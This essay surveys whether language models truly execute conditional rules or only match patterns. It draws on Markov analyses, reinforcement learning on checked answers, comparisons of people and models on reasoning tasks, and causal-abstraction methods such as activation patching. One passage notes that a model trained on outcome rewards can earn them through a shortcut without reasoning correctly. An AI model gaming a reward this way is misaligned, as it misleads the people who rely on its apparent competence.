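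Zekri and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a model small enough to write out. Its vocabulary is 0 and 1 and its context holds at most three digits, so it has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. They trained it on a sequence of 40 digits in which the next digit is 0 if the sum of the previous three is even and, presumably, 1 otherwise. (The paper prints 0 for both cases.) After 011 the sum is 2, so the next digit should be 0 and the next state 110. A program could produce this transition by adding the digits and checking whether the sum is even, or by looking up 011 in a list of eight stored answers. The Markov description contains only the table of transition probabilities, which is the same for both programs.

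*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) objects to the random-walk picture for a different reason. The probability of the next word depends on a changing context and many layers of internal processing, whereas a walk from word to word suggests fixed links between isolated words. Treating each whole context as a state answers this objection, but the description then also fits the theorem prover.

Højer acknowledges that a language model's function is obscured by layers of computation, but he is inclined to think this shouldn't change how we think of it, because training still optimizes the model to give the most likely next token. The argument then depends mainly on the second premise.

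### What the training objective settles

In the first stage of training, next-token prediction, engineers minimize the loss

$$-\log \kappa_\theta(w \mid x)$$

averaged over the whole text, where $w$ is the token that actually followed the context $x$. If the next word is "dog" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. At 0.97, it is about 0.03. Højer is right that no part of this formula mentions logic. One of the authors of the parrots paper has defended the metaphor on similar grounds. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, this author calls "parroting" central to how the models learn, since training rewards them for correctly predicting the next piece of text.

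But the loss depends only on the probability the model gives the right word. A lookup table, an odd/even shortcut and a comparison with 5 have the same loss wherever they give that word the same probability, so the training objective alone does not determine which mechanism the model learns.

Suppose engineers added logic to the objective by penalizing a model for every conclusion that doesn't follow from its prompt. A lookup table that covered all the training prompts would avoid every penalty without inferring anything. So whether the objective includes logic is poor evidence of whether the model contains any.

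Kambhampati makes the more cautious claim that nothing in the training of these models *suggests* principled reasoning. This claim is about what to expect before examining the models, and the size of the task gives some reason to expect more than retrieval. According to Zekri and colleagues, GPT-3 was trained on about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens, but a full table of its transitions would have about $10^{9632}$ nonzero entries. Training therefore can't have filled in the table entry by entry. The same is true of simple rules. With 100 possible thresholds, 100 possible numbers and two different output words from a list of 100, the dog/cat prompt has 99 million versions. Storing the answers would take an entry for each version, while one general procedure for comparing numbers and selecting words would handle them all.

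Training may not find the general procedure, and the three-digit model gives some support to the sceptics on this point. If its rule is the one assumed above, any sequence that obeys it repeats after at most four digits, so the training data contained at most four of the eight possible three-digit contexts. A program that applied the rule in every context, with the same small chance of error each time, would in the long run visit all eight equally often. The trained model visited the contexts in its training data much more often than the others. However, the network was tiny and had only 37 training examples, and a larger and more varied set might have led to a different result.

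Højer also notes that much depends on the choice of data. Engineers have successfully trained small models on text written or selected for the purpose, and he takes this success as a sign that the apparent reasoning comes from the data. It probably does, but a network that learned to test conditions would also have to learn that from data.

### Guarantees

The third premise, that a model's logic carries no guarantee, is also true of people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* notes that people who can correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistake 798 for odd. We don't conclude that they never apply the rule. Computers are more reliable, but a theorem prover running on a faulty memory chip can print a false theorem. A proof of correctness applies to the procedure, but any physical system that carries it out has some rate of error.

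Language models have an additional source of error. Their last step gives every token a probability above zero, and programs often pick the next token at random according to these probabilities. Even if a model compared every number with 5 correctly and gave the right word a probability of 0.999, this random choice would produce about one wrong word in a thousand.

Kambhampati has a better version of the point. He accepts that people also use shortcuts and memorized answers, but thinks a hunch counts as reasoning only if whoever has it can show from first principles that it is correct. Someone who mistakes 798 for a prime number can divide it by 2 and find the mistake. He reports that in two studies from his research group, language models did worse when they checked their own solutions, because they accepted wrong ones and rejected right ones. Those results are from the time of GPT-4 and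 may not hold for later models.

This version, however, no longer depends on a guarantee. It treats reasoning as the ability to carry out a check, which fallible people have. If "logical and systematic" in the fourth premise means "never wrong", people don't execute conditionals either. If it means something weaker, the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that models fail to meet it.

### Which regularities?

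Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, point out that if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract, practically everything a model does counts as pattern matching. "Read the condition, test it, and write the word it selects" is also a pattern, and it appears throughout texts that apply rules correctly. A model that reproduced this pattern for every rule and every number would be doing what most people mean by executing a conditional.

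Proponents of the view therefore need to specify which regularities they mean. Zimmerman and colleagues formulate a narrower claim, the "strong stochastic parrot" hypothesis, on which a model's behaviour can ultimately be explained by which tokens occur together, surface grammar and similar patterns. This claim is testable, and they argue that it is false because several models at least partly followed written rules for invented languages that went against familiar patterns. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) take a milder position, suggesting that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association.

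### Training on checked answers

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. If $R(x, y)$ is the checker's reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training tries to raise the expected reward:

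$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)]$$

When a prompt reverses a rule that is common in the training text, matching that text favours the old answer, but the checker rewards only the new one. The second premise is therefore false as it stands for models trained this way, because part of their training rewards correct answers whether or not they are common. The blog post *Polly wants a better argument* uses this to pose a dilemma for Bender and colleagues, who defined a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text. If their argument applies only to such systems, it does not cover today's leading models, and if it is meant to cover those models as well, its conclusion goes beyond its premises.

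Defenders can use the weaker premise that the reward depends on the answer and not on how the model reached it, so a shortcut can still earn the reward. More varied problems discourage shortcuts, but only those that lead to wrong answers on the problems in the set. The title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about models that write out their working.

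The method also has a limited range. *SARL* (2026) notes that it relies heavily on tasks with objective answers and automatic checkers. A program can easily check whether a model flagged every order over 500 dollars, but checking whether it followed "refuse if the request asks for medical advice" is much harder, since people disagree about which requests do.

Some defenders of this view reply that reasoning models do not differ from earlier models in any important way. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes the hidden notes that a reasoning model writes before its answer as self-prompting, and still classes current models as "stochastic engines". *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning models are no longer mere stochastic parrots, because they learn from their own output. The notes consist of predicted tokens, but so would a correct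 derivation, so this fact alone does not show that the model is only reproducing regularities.

Training on checked answers thus gives some reason to expect models to learn general procedures in areas where checkers are good and problems are varied, but it doesn't show that a particular model has learned one.

### The burden of proof and a prediction

The five-step argument fails to show that models cannot execute conditionals, but it is fair to ask anyone who claims that they do for evidence. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) cite a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a researcher who names the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent". McDermott advised calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The same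 caution applies when a model prints "7 is greater than 5, so dog", because the text describes a comparison but doesn't establish that one took place.

Zimmerman and colleagues reject the strong parrot hypothesis, but they agree that plausible output does not show what process produced it. By the same reasoning, one wrong answer does not show that a model was only retrieving text, since the error could also come from a misread number or from random sampling.

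The view also predicts that compliance will fall where the training data are thin. Kambhampati's group tested this on planning problems from Blocks World, a standard block-stacking exercise. GPT-4 solved about 30 percent of the original problems. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, its performance collapsed, although the logic of the problems was unchanged and ordinary planning programs still solved them easily.

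A prediction of this kind is easier to defend than a claim about a fixed limit. According to a commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller claimed that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Language models now do this routinely. But a drop in performance can have other causes. Strange names may make a rule harder to read without affecting what the model does once it has read it. A cleaner test would combine familiar words and numbers in an unfamiliar way, for instance by swapping "dog" and "cat" in a rule that mostly appears the other way round in the training data. A model that relies on the familiar pairing should make more mistakes after the swap, while one that tests the number and reads the output words from the prompt should do about equally well on both versions.

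## The view that pattern matching can be inference

A person would probably also make more mistakes after someone swapped "dog" and "cat" in a familiar rule, but we wouldn't conclude from this that the person never makes inferences. Some psychologists and linguists therefore reject the contrast between matching patterns and inferring. They think people's everyday inferences are themselves a kind of pattern matching, so evidence that a language model matches patterns doesn't show that it fails to infer.

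The psychologists Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan defend a version of this view in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. By pattern matching they mean using stored knowledge to respond to a whole situation, including the particular objects in it. A system that works this way doesn't reduce a problem to an abstract form such as "if P then Q", so a change of topic can change its answer even when the logic stays the same. This view suggests that a system executes the conditional in the dog/cat rule if the rule and the number together lead it to the right word in roughly the way familiar cues lead a person to a conclusion.

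The main argument is a comparison with people. People make inferences even though their inferences depend on what the problem is about, so the same dependence in a model's answers can't show that the model makes no inferences.

### People and models on the same questions

Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 short questions about everyday events, each with two possible answers. In a typical question, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. They gave each of 142 people 55 of the questions, and gave 46 models the full set.

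People answered 71 percent of the questions correctly. In a follow-up that used different objects in the same scenarios, 79 percent gave the right answer when coffee was on the table, but fewer than 1 percent did when it was stew. Participants tended to repeat their mistakes when asked the same question again later, which suggests that they weren't just guessing.

Many of the questions that were hard for people were also hard for the models. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers most resembled people's, was right 61 percent of the time. Across 22 groups of questions, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was lower, at 0.40, in the follow-up, where only the object changed.

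The reason the objects matter is less clear. People did better with compass directions when the landmark was a city (64 percent) than when it was a nearby object such as a painting (58 percent). Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind a room, where people don't usually think in terms of north and south. If so, people should do better with "left" and "in front of" for paintings than for cities. The paper's discussion reports that they did, but its results show the opposite, with 67 percent for nearby objects and 75 percent for distant ones.

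Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, to find out what made the models resemble people. They used activation patching, which copies a head's state from one run of the model into another. They classed a head as content-sensitive if its effect on the answer depended more on a change such as "painting" to "mountain", and as abstraction-sensitive if it depended more on a change such as "north" to "south". When they switched off the most content-sensitive heads, the model's answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads had a smaller effect than switching off heads at random. The pattern held when they combined results from 15 models.

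Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models answer like people because they match patterns. They don't deny that models and people can also represent abstract structure, and they found attention heads that did so in the models.

### Which "if"?

These questions were about causes and effects and contained no rules of the form "if P, then Q". For explicit conditionals, defenders of the view can add that critics often judge models by the wrong standard, because "if" means something different in classical logic than in ordinary speech.

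In classical logic, "if A then B" is a material conditional, which is false when A is true and B is false, and true otherwise. So "if Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" is true whenever Mark is barefoot or his TV works, though most people would find it a strange thing to say.

One rival account holds that people accept a conditional to the extent that B is probable given A, written $P(B \mid A)$. Suppose someone has rolled a die out of sight and says, "If it shows more than 4, it shows 6." The material conditional is false only if the die shows 5, so its probability is 5/6. But a roll above 4 is equally likely to be a 5 or a 6, so the conditional probability is only 1/2. In general,

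$$P(\text{not } A \text{ or } B) = 1 - P(A)\,\bigl(1 - P(B \mid A)\bigr)$$

When A is very unlikely, the material conditional is almost certainly true, whatever B is. When A is certain, both probabilities equal the probability of B, so the two accounts agree. This limits how much the choice between accounts of "if" can excuse a model that breaks a rule. For example, given the dog/cat rule and the number 7, the required output is "dog" on either account.

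Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, make a broader case against formal logic as a standard. They argue that speakers rely on a huge network of flexible, context-dependent patterns. If someone says that a boy is depressed and then that he is not depressed, listeners rarely call this a contradiction. They may suppose that his doctors disagree, or that he is sad but not clinically depressed. However, Weissweiler and colleagues accept that mathematics, logic and programming languages do depend on rules with variables. The dog/cat prompt is written in English, but it works much more like a line of code than like the statements about the boy.

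### How people and models judge conditionals

Probability doesn't fully explain why it sounds wrong to say that if Mark is wearing socks, his TV works. His TV probably works, so it probably works given that he is wearing socks. On another account, "if A, then B" also requires A to be relevant to B.

In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026) tested whether models respond to both factors. They used 144 conditionals from an earlier experiment with people. In some, A supports B ("If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned"). In others, A counts against B or is irrelevant to it, as in the claim that Nicole will get sunburned if she knows what a computer is. Four models from 2024 rated how probable B was given A, and separately how probable and how acceptable the whole conditional was.

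All four models gave higher ratings to conditionals with a higher conditional probability. Three also responded clearly to relevance, while the fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so only when its prompt included worked examples or asked it to reason step by step. On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, people gave supportive conditionals an average of 0.19. Qwen 2.5 72B came close with 0.16, but the other three models averaged between 0.01 and 0.06. Larger models weren't consistently closer to people than smaller ones. So these models responded to roughly the same features as people, but combined them less consistently.

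*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish and found a sharper difference. In one kind of question, Mary has said that Paul will get 50 euros if he mows the lawn, the lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether Paul got the money. The material conditional leaves this open, but people answered "no" more than 88 percent of the time. They read "if" as "if and only if", as the shop presumably does in its rule about orders over 500 dollars.

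In the other kind of conditional, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. John isn't hungry. People answered that there is pizza anyway 57 percent of the time, since John's hunger doesn't affect whether there is pizza in the oven.

Few models made this distinction. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept closely to the material conditional and rarely gave the expected answer to either kind of question. Another eight read every "if" as "if and only if", which gave them the expected answer about the money but the wrong one about the pizza. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave the expected answer to 97 percent of questions like Paul's and 17 percent of those like John's. Models trained for reasoning did no better overall than the others.

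These results are a problem for the claim that models and people infer in the same way. People read more into "if" in some sentences than in others, but many models applied one interpretation whatever the sentence was about. A low score isn't necessarily a failure of logic, though. Morosi and colleagues counted only the answer they expected from people as correct, so a model that said the information was insufficient would get no credit, even though that answer is correct in classical logic.

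### Wason's four cards

The best-known evidence that people's use of conditionals depends on content comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. People see a set of cards, each with a number on one side and a letter on the other, and must decide which ones to turn over to check the rule "if the number is odd, then the letter is uppercase".

| Card shows | Could it break the rule? |
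|---|---|
| 7 | yes, if the letter on the back is lowercase |
| 8 | no, because the rule doesn't cover even numbers |
| D | no, because any number on the back is allowed |
| d | yes, if the number on the back is odd |

The answer is 7 and d. Fewer than 10 percent of people get it right, and a typical wrong answer is 7 and D. Yet people do much better with a rule such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". They see they need to check the case with blood and the nurse without gloves. The two problems have the same logical form, so someone who applied a single abstract procedure to both should do equally well on them.

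Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 160 problems of this kind. Half used deontic rules, which state what someone must or must not do, and half used arbitrary rules about things like numbers and letters. A model had to choose exactly the two right cards. Every model did better on the deontic rules, by 5 to 45 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen3 32B solved 98.8 percent of the deontic problems and 60 percent of the arbitrary ones. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 17.5 and 12.5 percent.

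Familiarity with the puzzle doesn't easily explain this, since textbooks use the version with numbers and letters. Most of the conditionals that companies write for their models are deontic, so a test with arbitrary rules might underestimate how well a model handles them.

Psychologists disagree about why people choose 7 and D. Wason blamed confirmation bias, a tendency to look for cases that fit the rule. Others blame matching bias, a tendency to pick whatever the rule mentions and overlook the word "not". To separate the two, researchers change the rule to "if the number is odd, then the letter is not uppercase". Confirmation bias predicts that people will now choose 7 and d, the cards that fit this rule. People still tend to choose 7 and D, as matching bias predicts. This is the right answer to the new problem, so people can comply with the instructions while ignoring a word that reverses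 half of the rule.

Abe and colleagues found that the models' errors on deontic rules also fitted matching bias better than confirmation bias. Llama 3.3 70B always chose the card that contradicted the "then" part when the rule named what was on the card, but only 47.5 percent of the time when the rule didn't name it. However, the evidence comes mainly from the weaker models. Three of the four reasoning models made almost no errors on deontic rules. On arbitrary rules, when the reasoning models chose cards that couldn't break the rule, they more often chose cards the rule didn't name, which is the opposite of matching.

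### Valid conclusions that people reject

Wason's puzzle is about people who fail to do what logic requires. People also reject some conclusions that logic allows, and seem right to do so. Suppose someone tells you that if Anne is in Sweden, then she is not in Stockholm. You then learn that Anne is in Stockholm. By modus tollens, Anne is not in Sweden, but almost nobody who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden would conclude this.

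Conditional probability explains this well. Most of Sweden is outside Stockholm, so the first statement is a reasonable guess about Anne. When we learn that she is in Stockholm, we drop the guess but still believe that Stockholm is in Sweden. If the statement had been about Germany, it would have had no exceptions, and we could correctly conclude that Anne is not in Germany.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, built 12,800 such problems and paired each with an ordinary one that differed only in a name, such as Germany instead of Sweden. They asked seven models whether the conclusion followed from the premises. To get that pair right, a model had to reject the conclusion about Sweden and accept the one about Germany. Random answers would get 25 percent of pairs right.

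| Model | Rejected the impossible conclusion (%) | Accepted the ordinary conclusion (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74 | 86 | 61 |
| Llama 3 70B | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 91 | 48 |
| Phi-3 medium | 38 | 90 | 29 |
| Phi-3 mini | 21 | 100 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 100 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7 | 100 | 7 |

Chan and colleagues removed every city that any of the models failed to place in its country, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the low scores. More explicit wording helped somewhat. When the prompt presented Anne's location as fact and asked the model to use common sense, GPT-4o got 32 percent of pairs right and Gemma 31 percent.

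Chan and colleagues describe the models as applying logical rules too rigidly. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the prompt asks. Some of their prompts asked whether the premises "entail" the conclusion, and by the textbook definition they do, so GPT-4o's "yes" was correct. Other prompts used looser words such as "support", but the choice of word had no consistent effect. Chan and colleagues also didn't give their problems to people, relying instead on three earlier experiments, with 28 to 80 participants each, in which people generally avoided such conclusions.

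All seven models date from 2024. Morosi and colleagues' late-2025 tests of newer models suggest that the literal reading of "if" has not disappeared. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) sets up a broader test that labels each pattern of argument separately for formal validity and everyday acceptability. One pattern is Ross's paradox, the step from "you must post the letter" to "you must post the letter or burn it", which standard logics of obligation allow and most people reject. With separate labels, a tester can measure what the paper calls "formalist bias" without treating every difference from people's judgments as an error.

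Like the results about Paul and John, RULEBREAKERS counts against the idea that models reason like people. It is also a problem for critics who think models can only respond to surface content. Gemma 2 27B accepted nearly every conclusion of the right form, whether the country was Germany or Sweden, while people based their answers on the content.

### What shared errors can show

Models and people may make the same mistakes for different reasons. Suppose a child applies the dog/cat rule, misreads 3 as 8 and answers "dog". The odd/even system also answers "dog" for 3. The child compared a number with 5 and the system didn't, so the shared error isn't evidence of a shared mechanism. Orth and colleagues also note that the similar ratings in their own results could be a coincidence.

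Language models could also pick up human errors from the text they learn from, without going through the process that led people to make them. Studdiford and Lupyan tested two simple versions of this explanation and found that neither the frequency of three-word sequences nor how predictable the text was for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, accounted for the resemblance. This makes crude word statistics an unlikely explanation, though a larger model could still have learned the errors from text in a subtler way.

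They answer the general objection by saying that they looked at mechanisms as well as errors. But they could switch off attention heads only in models, and they acknowledge that nobody can do the same with people's mental representations. The experiment supports a claim about what makes models resemble people, but the further claim that people work the same way still depends on behavioural evidence.

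The best models, DeepSeek-R1 (90 percent correct) and GPT-5.2 (87 percent correct), also matched people's answers less closely because they avoided common mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that these models may have learned from better training which abstractions suit which task, while still relying on pattern matching. That may be true, but their experiments don't test it, and they didn't examine the models' internals.

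A different objection is that a model's wrong answers aren't errors of reasoning. *Position* (2025) makes this objection about base models, which have been trained only to predict the next token. Given "if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Sam made dinner", such a model may continue with "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow. According to the paper, this isn't a fallacy, and the model's valid conclusions aren't deductions, because the model was trained only to produce plausible text. The objection is weaker for models that developers have also trained on checked answers. It also holds only if an inference needs the right aim, which defenders of the pattern-matching view can deny, since someone who says that the stew gets warmer probably wasn't aiming at logical validity either.

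The original comparison with people shows only that a model could be sensitive to content and still make inferences. To show that a model does make inferences, we would need evidence about how it produces its answers, and resemblance to people is only weak evidence of that.

### Reasoning with effort

People can also reason better than they usually do. Someone who chooses the wrong cards can usually follow the explanation, draw up the table and solve the next puzzle correctly. Critics may say that this ability is the real standard for inference and that quick answers about soup fall short of it.

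Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can step back and notice their mistakes, but reply that success at formal problems often depends on diagrams, pen and paper, and procedures learned at school. They know of no evidence that such training improves everyday reasoning. Abstraction can even be a disadvantage in everyday life, where the right conclusion often depends on details that a formal rule leaves out, as it did with Anne and Stockholm.

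This is a good defence of everyday inference, but it helps less with the dog/cat rule. That rule is the sort of problem people use a formal procedure for, and its only relevant detail is whether the number is greater than 5. Defenders could answer that formal procedures are also made of patterns. A pupil doing long division recognizes that 7 times 8 is 56 and writes it down, and the new line on the page prompts her next step. Each step is a learned response to a cue, yet together they give the right result for numbers she has never divided. A model could execute a conditional in the same way, as long as its patterns respond to the condition in the rule. The odd/even shortcut is a pattern that doesn't respond to that condition.

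## The view that the right causal structure is enough

Whether a system responds to the condition in a rule depends on what causes what inside it, and some philosophers and computer scientists think that nothing else matters. On their view, a system executes the dog/cat rule if the number in the prompt sets an internal state that represents whether the number is greater than 5, and that state determines the word. Forcing the state from "yes" to "no" would then change the output from "dog" to "cat", even though the prompt still contained a 7. They think it makes no difference what the system is made of, how it learned, or whether it understands anything.

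The odd/even shortcut fails this standard because its internal state tracks whether a number is odd rather than how large it is. It is harder to explain why a large lookup table should fail, since it gives the right word for every number it contains. An older debate about knowledge of language suggests an answer.

### One state or a hundred

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One theory of the language has a hundred lines, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has twenty-one lines, one for each word and one for how a name and a predicate combine. Like Quine's two grammars, the theories agree on every sentence, so we can't choose between them by testing whether a speaker understands the sentences.

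Evans argued that the two theories still describe different speakers. A speaker tacitly knows the shorter theory if, for each word, she has a single state that helps to explain her understanding of all ten sentences containing it. If an injury destroyed her state for "bald", she would stop understanding all ten sentences containing that word, whereas a speaker with a hundred separate states could lose one sentence and keep the rest. Neither speaker has to be able to state a theory. Martin Davies later generalized this into the requirement that a speaker's causal structure match the structure of the theory's derivations. If the theory derives many conclusions from one line, the speaker must have one state that is a common cause of her understanding of the corresponding sentences.

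The same requirement separates a lookup table for the numbers 0 to 999 from a system that compares each number with 5. The table has a thousand entries, and damage to one entry changes one answer. In the comparing system, the answers for the 994 numbers from 6 to 999 all depend on the same state, so one change to what that state causes can change every "dog" answer to "cat".

### Rocks, walls and programs

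This standard requires us to say which physical states stand for what. Philosophers met the same problem when they asked what it takes for an object to run a program. A simple answer is that an object runs a program if we can map its states onto the program's states so that they occur in the right order.

Hilary Putnam, who had once favoured a view of this kind, argued in 1988 that its requirement is far too easy to meet. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B over four seconds, one each second. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can call its states in those seconds r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define "A" as "r1 or r3" and "B" as "r2 or r4", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. A similar definition would work for any other program. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him is so complex that some pattern in the movement of its molecules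 should match the word processor WordStar.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that these mappings cover only what the object actually did. A program also specifies what the system would have done in other circumstances. For example, if the system had started in B, it would have moved to A. To implement the program, a system must satisfy such counterfactual conditionals about its own states, and Putnam's mapping gives us no reason to think the rock does.

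Chalmers found that this requirement alone is too weak. An object can meet it with only a clock, which enters a new state every second, and a dial, which keeps its initial setting. Together they record where the object started and how much time has passed. We can assign program states to these records so that all the counterfactuals come out true, even though the object does nothing but keep time. Chalmers therefore also required the program's states to have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the object's parts must affect one another as the program specifies.

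### The rule as a causal model

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this idea precise using causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a function for each variable that calculates its value from other variables. The dog/cat rule needs three variables: the number $N$, the condition $G$ and the word $W$.

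$$G = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad W = \begin{cases} \text{dog} & \text{if } G = 1 \\ \text{cat} & \text{if } G = 0 \end{cases}$$

If $N$ is 7, then $G$ is 1 and $W$ is "dog". To intervene on $G$, we replace its function with a fixed value. Suppose we leave $N$ at 7 but fix $G$ at 0. $W$ still depends on $G$, so the output becomes "cat". In a different model, $N$ might determine both $G$ and $W$ directly, with $G$ influencing nothing. That model gives the same answers in normal use, but its output would still be "dog" after the intervention.

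Researchers often take the fixed value from another run, which makes the change an interchange intervention. For example, they run the model on a source number, 3, and note that $G$ is 0. Then they run it on a base number, 7, with $G$ fixed at 0.

Activation patching, which Studdiford and Lupyan used on attention heads, does the same thing in a neural network. The researcher overwrites some neurons in the base run with their values from the source run and lets the rest of the network continue as usual. If the neurons carry the condition, the output should match what the causal model gives under the corresponding intervention. If they carry oddness, the results differ for some pairs of numbers:

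| Base | Source | Output if the copied state carries "greater than 5" | Output if it carries "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | dog | dog |
| 7 | 2 | cat | cat |
| 7 | 3 | cat | dog |
| 2 | 8 | dog | cat |

Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of such pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with the same output from the patched network and the algorithm}}{\text{number of pairs tested}}$$

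The odd/even system would score 50 percent on the four pairs in the table, but 100 percent on pairs drawn only from the original test numbers, 2, 4, 7 and 9. Patching therefore requires as much care in choosing inputs as behavioural testing does. A state that held only the chosen word would also pass all four tests, so researchers check whether a state still works with other answer words.

### From neurons to variables

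A network has thousands of neurons or more, while the model of the dog/cat rule has three variables. Causal abstraction is the relation that connects them. It uses one map, $\tau$, from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and another, $\omega$, from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention $i$ that the second map covers,

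$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network and $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run the algorithm. The equation holds when both sides give the same result.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone does not specify where the network represents each variable. A stricter version assigns each variable its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches,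 then compares the results.

In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons compare the first pair of objects, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and the other computes $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both neurons are 0 if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. We can therefore read the variable "the first pair matches" by checking whether the two neurons are equal.

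Trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons and use the same neurons for several variables. In earlier work, Geiger and other researchers trained a network on this puzzle but couldn't match groups of its neurons to the algorithm's variables. They succeeded after rotating the space of neuron values, which amounts to describing the same activity with different coordinates.

An example with two neurons shows what a change of coordinates does. Suppose their sum encodes the condition, with a positive sum for "yes", and their difference encodes something unrelated. In the base run the neurons are 3 and 1, so the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. In the source run both are −1, so the sum is −2 and the difference is 0. To copy only the condition, we take the sum of −2 from the source and keep the difference of 2 from the base, which sets the neurons to 0 and −2. Neither neuron had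 its new value in either run, so copying individual neurons could not have produced this change.

An alignment map is a function that converts neuron values into new coordinates. Researchers don't usually know the right coordinates in advance, so they train the map. They choose an algorithm, patch many pairs of inputs, and adjust the map until the patched outputs match the algorithm's. They then measure IIA on pairs they didn't train on. Accordingly, Geiger and colleagues define a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm abstracts the network after some change of coordinates from a suitable class. Most of the dispute is about which classes are suitable.

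### When a state represents the condition

The causal view also requires the internal state to stand for "greater than 5". Geiger and colleagues use three criteria for when a state represents a property in a task:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the state can be wrong about the property.

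A thermometer taped to the side of the computer might meet the first criterion if the room warmed up whenever the number was large, but it would fail the second because the computer does not use the reading. Activation patching tests whether a network uses a state, because changing a state it does not use has no effect on the output.

Misrepresentation is a harder problem. Suppose a network handles every number correctly except 5, for which its internal state is "yes" and its output is "dog". We could say, as seems natural, that the state wrongly represents 5 as greater than 5, or we could say that it correctly represents "greater than 4". The second description fits the network's behaviour perfectly. If we always choose the algorithm that fits best, the network never misrepresents anything and instead implements a different rule.

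Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer the less accurate description. The larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, or the less accurate description may be simpler and predict more. The second reason has some force when a prompt states a threshold. If the network also handles thresholds of 3, 8 and 20 correctly, then "it compares the number with the stated threshold and makes a mistake at 5" explains more than a separate rule for each prompt. What the network represents then depends partly on which description explains it best, as well as on what its states cause.

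### Any network, any algorithm

Putnam's objection has returned in a stronger form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every network that meets five conditions implements every algorithm for the task it performs. The conditions are fairly mild:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
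- No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different internal states.
- From every layer, the network can reach every possible output, given suitable neuron values.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof depends on a network having more possible internal states than inputs, even though both are infinite in number. The inputs can be listed, so the internal states that occur in practice can be too. But neurons take real-number values, and there are too many possible combinations of real numbers to list. Almost all of a network's possible states therefore never occur, and the map can send them anywhere.

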